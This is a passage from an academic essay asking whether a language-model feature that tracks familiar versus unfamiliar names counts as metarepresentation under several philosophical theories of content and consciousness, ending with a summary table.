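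With the newline, though, the position identifies the target only as whatever is there. The answer text and the activations that produced it are both at that position, so the signal could apply to either. Partial content therefore makes it easier for a simple signal to be a metarepresentation, but it also leaves less information to show that the signal is about an internal state.

### No definite content

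Finally, there may be no fact about whether the feature means "rare name" or "this model has no facts about this name". More evidence could tell us if we simply didn't know which it means, but if the content is indeterminate, both readings would remain equally good even after every measurement, as may be true of the kimu's brain state.

Indeterminate content would undermine both arguments, because the feature would be neither definitely a metarepresentation nor definitely limited to first-order content. Someone who follows Carruthers might still prefer the first-order reading as more cautious, but that would only be a choice about how to describe the feature.

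For theories that rely on function, indeterminacy is most likely when two conditions always occurred together while the signal was acquiring its function. During the kimu's evolution, seeing red always went with safety. In language models, the link between how common a name is and whether the model knows the relevant facts is much looser. Llama 3 8B failed to complete about half of the factual statements correctly even for the most-viewed subjects. A model that relied only on how common a name is would be too confident on many of these statements, so training had an opportunity to favour a signal that followed the model's facts more closely, though whether it did is an empirical question. This is some reason to think that the feature's content is not hopelessly indeterminate, although a missing answer about a famous person doesn't mean that the model has no facts about them.

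Pain and Mann's pluralism is another way to accept several readings. They argue that cognitive scientists use different notions of representation for different explanatory purposes, and that philosophers should clarify these notions rather than look for a single one. On this approach, "unfamiliar name" could be the right description for someone who wants to predict what the attention heads will do, and "this model lacks the facts" for someone who wants to explain why refusing was a good idea for one model but not for another. Not every description is acceptable, though, since a researcher who uses the second one has to show that the feature differs between the two models.

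### What higher-order theories of consciousness would add

Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when its subject represents it in a suitable way. Singh and colleagues distinguish theories that model this representation on perception, as an inner sense that scans first-order states, from theories that model it on thought. David Rosenthal's is the best-known theory of the second kind. For him, the higher-order thought is that one is oneself in a certain state, so it has to represent both a subject and a state that the subject is currently in.

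*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, 2023) turns several scientific theories of consciousness into lists of properties to look for in AI systems. The properties for higher-order theories include monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise, and a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions that tends to update its beliefs in line with this monitoring. This is closer to the lighter notion of metarepresentation, because it concerns reliability, but it also requires the signal to affect what the system accepts as true across many situations. An effect on refusals, or on the answer to a question about injected thoughts, would not be enough. Meeting this requirement wouldn't establish that a system is conscious, since the theories themselves are in dispute.

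### One feature under six notions

The known-name feature shows how much depends on the notion of metarepresentation. Every row of the table is compatible with the same experimental results:

| What a metarepresentation requires | Does the feature qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Activity that correlates with a property of the model's representations | Yes | It separates names the model has facts about from names it doesn't |
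| A second-order content that explains more than any first-order one (Carruthers) | Not on current evidence | "Rare name" or "familiar name" also explains the effects of steering |
| A content that explains why using the signal succeeds (Millikan, Shea) | Plausibly | Answering succeeds when this model has the facts, if stored facts count as representations |
| The function of indicating a property of a representation (Dretske) | Unclear | Nobody knows whether training kept the feature because it indicated stored facts or familiarity |
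| Representing a state as something true or false (Perner) | No | One number can't carry the content of the stored facts |
| A thought that one is oneself in a certain state (Rosenthal) | No | The feature responds to a name, and nothing in it refers to a subject or to a current state |

More evidence could change the verdicts in the second, third and fourth rows. If the feature followed each model's own facts when fame is held constant, Carruthers's requirement would be nearly met, and the other two verdicts would become firmer. If it followed fame, the case in the third row would weaken but not disappear, because a signal can represent a condition that it tracks badly. The last two verdicts would stay the same either way, so someone who holds Perner's or Rosenthal's notion can accept all the evidence about this feature and still deny that it is a metarepresentation.
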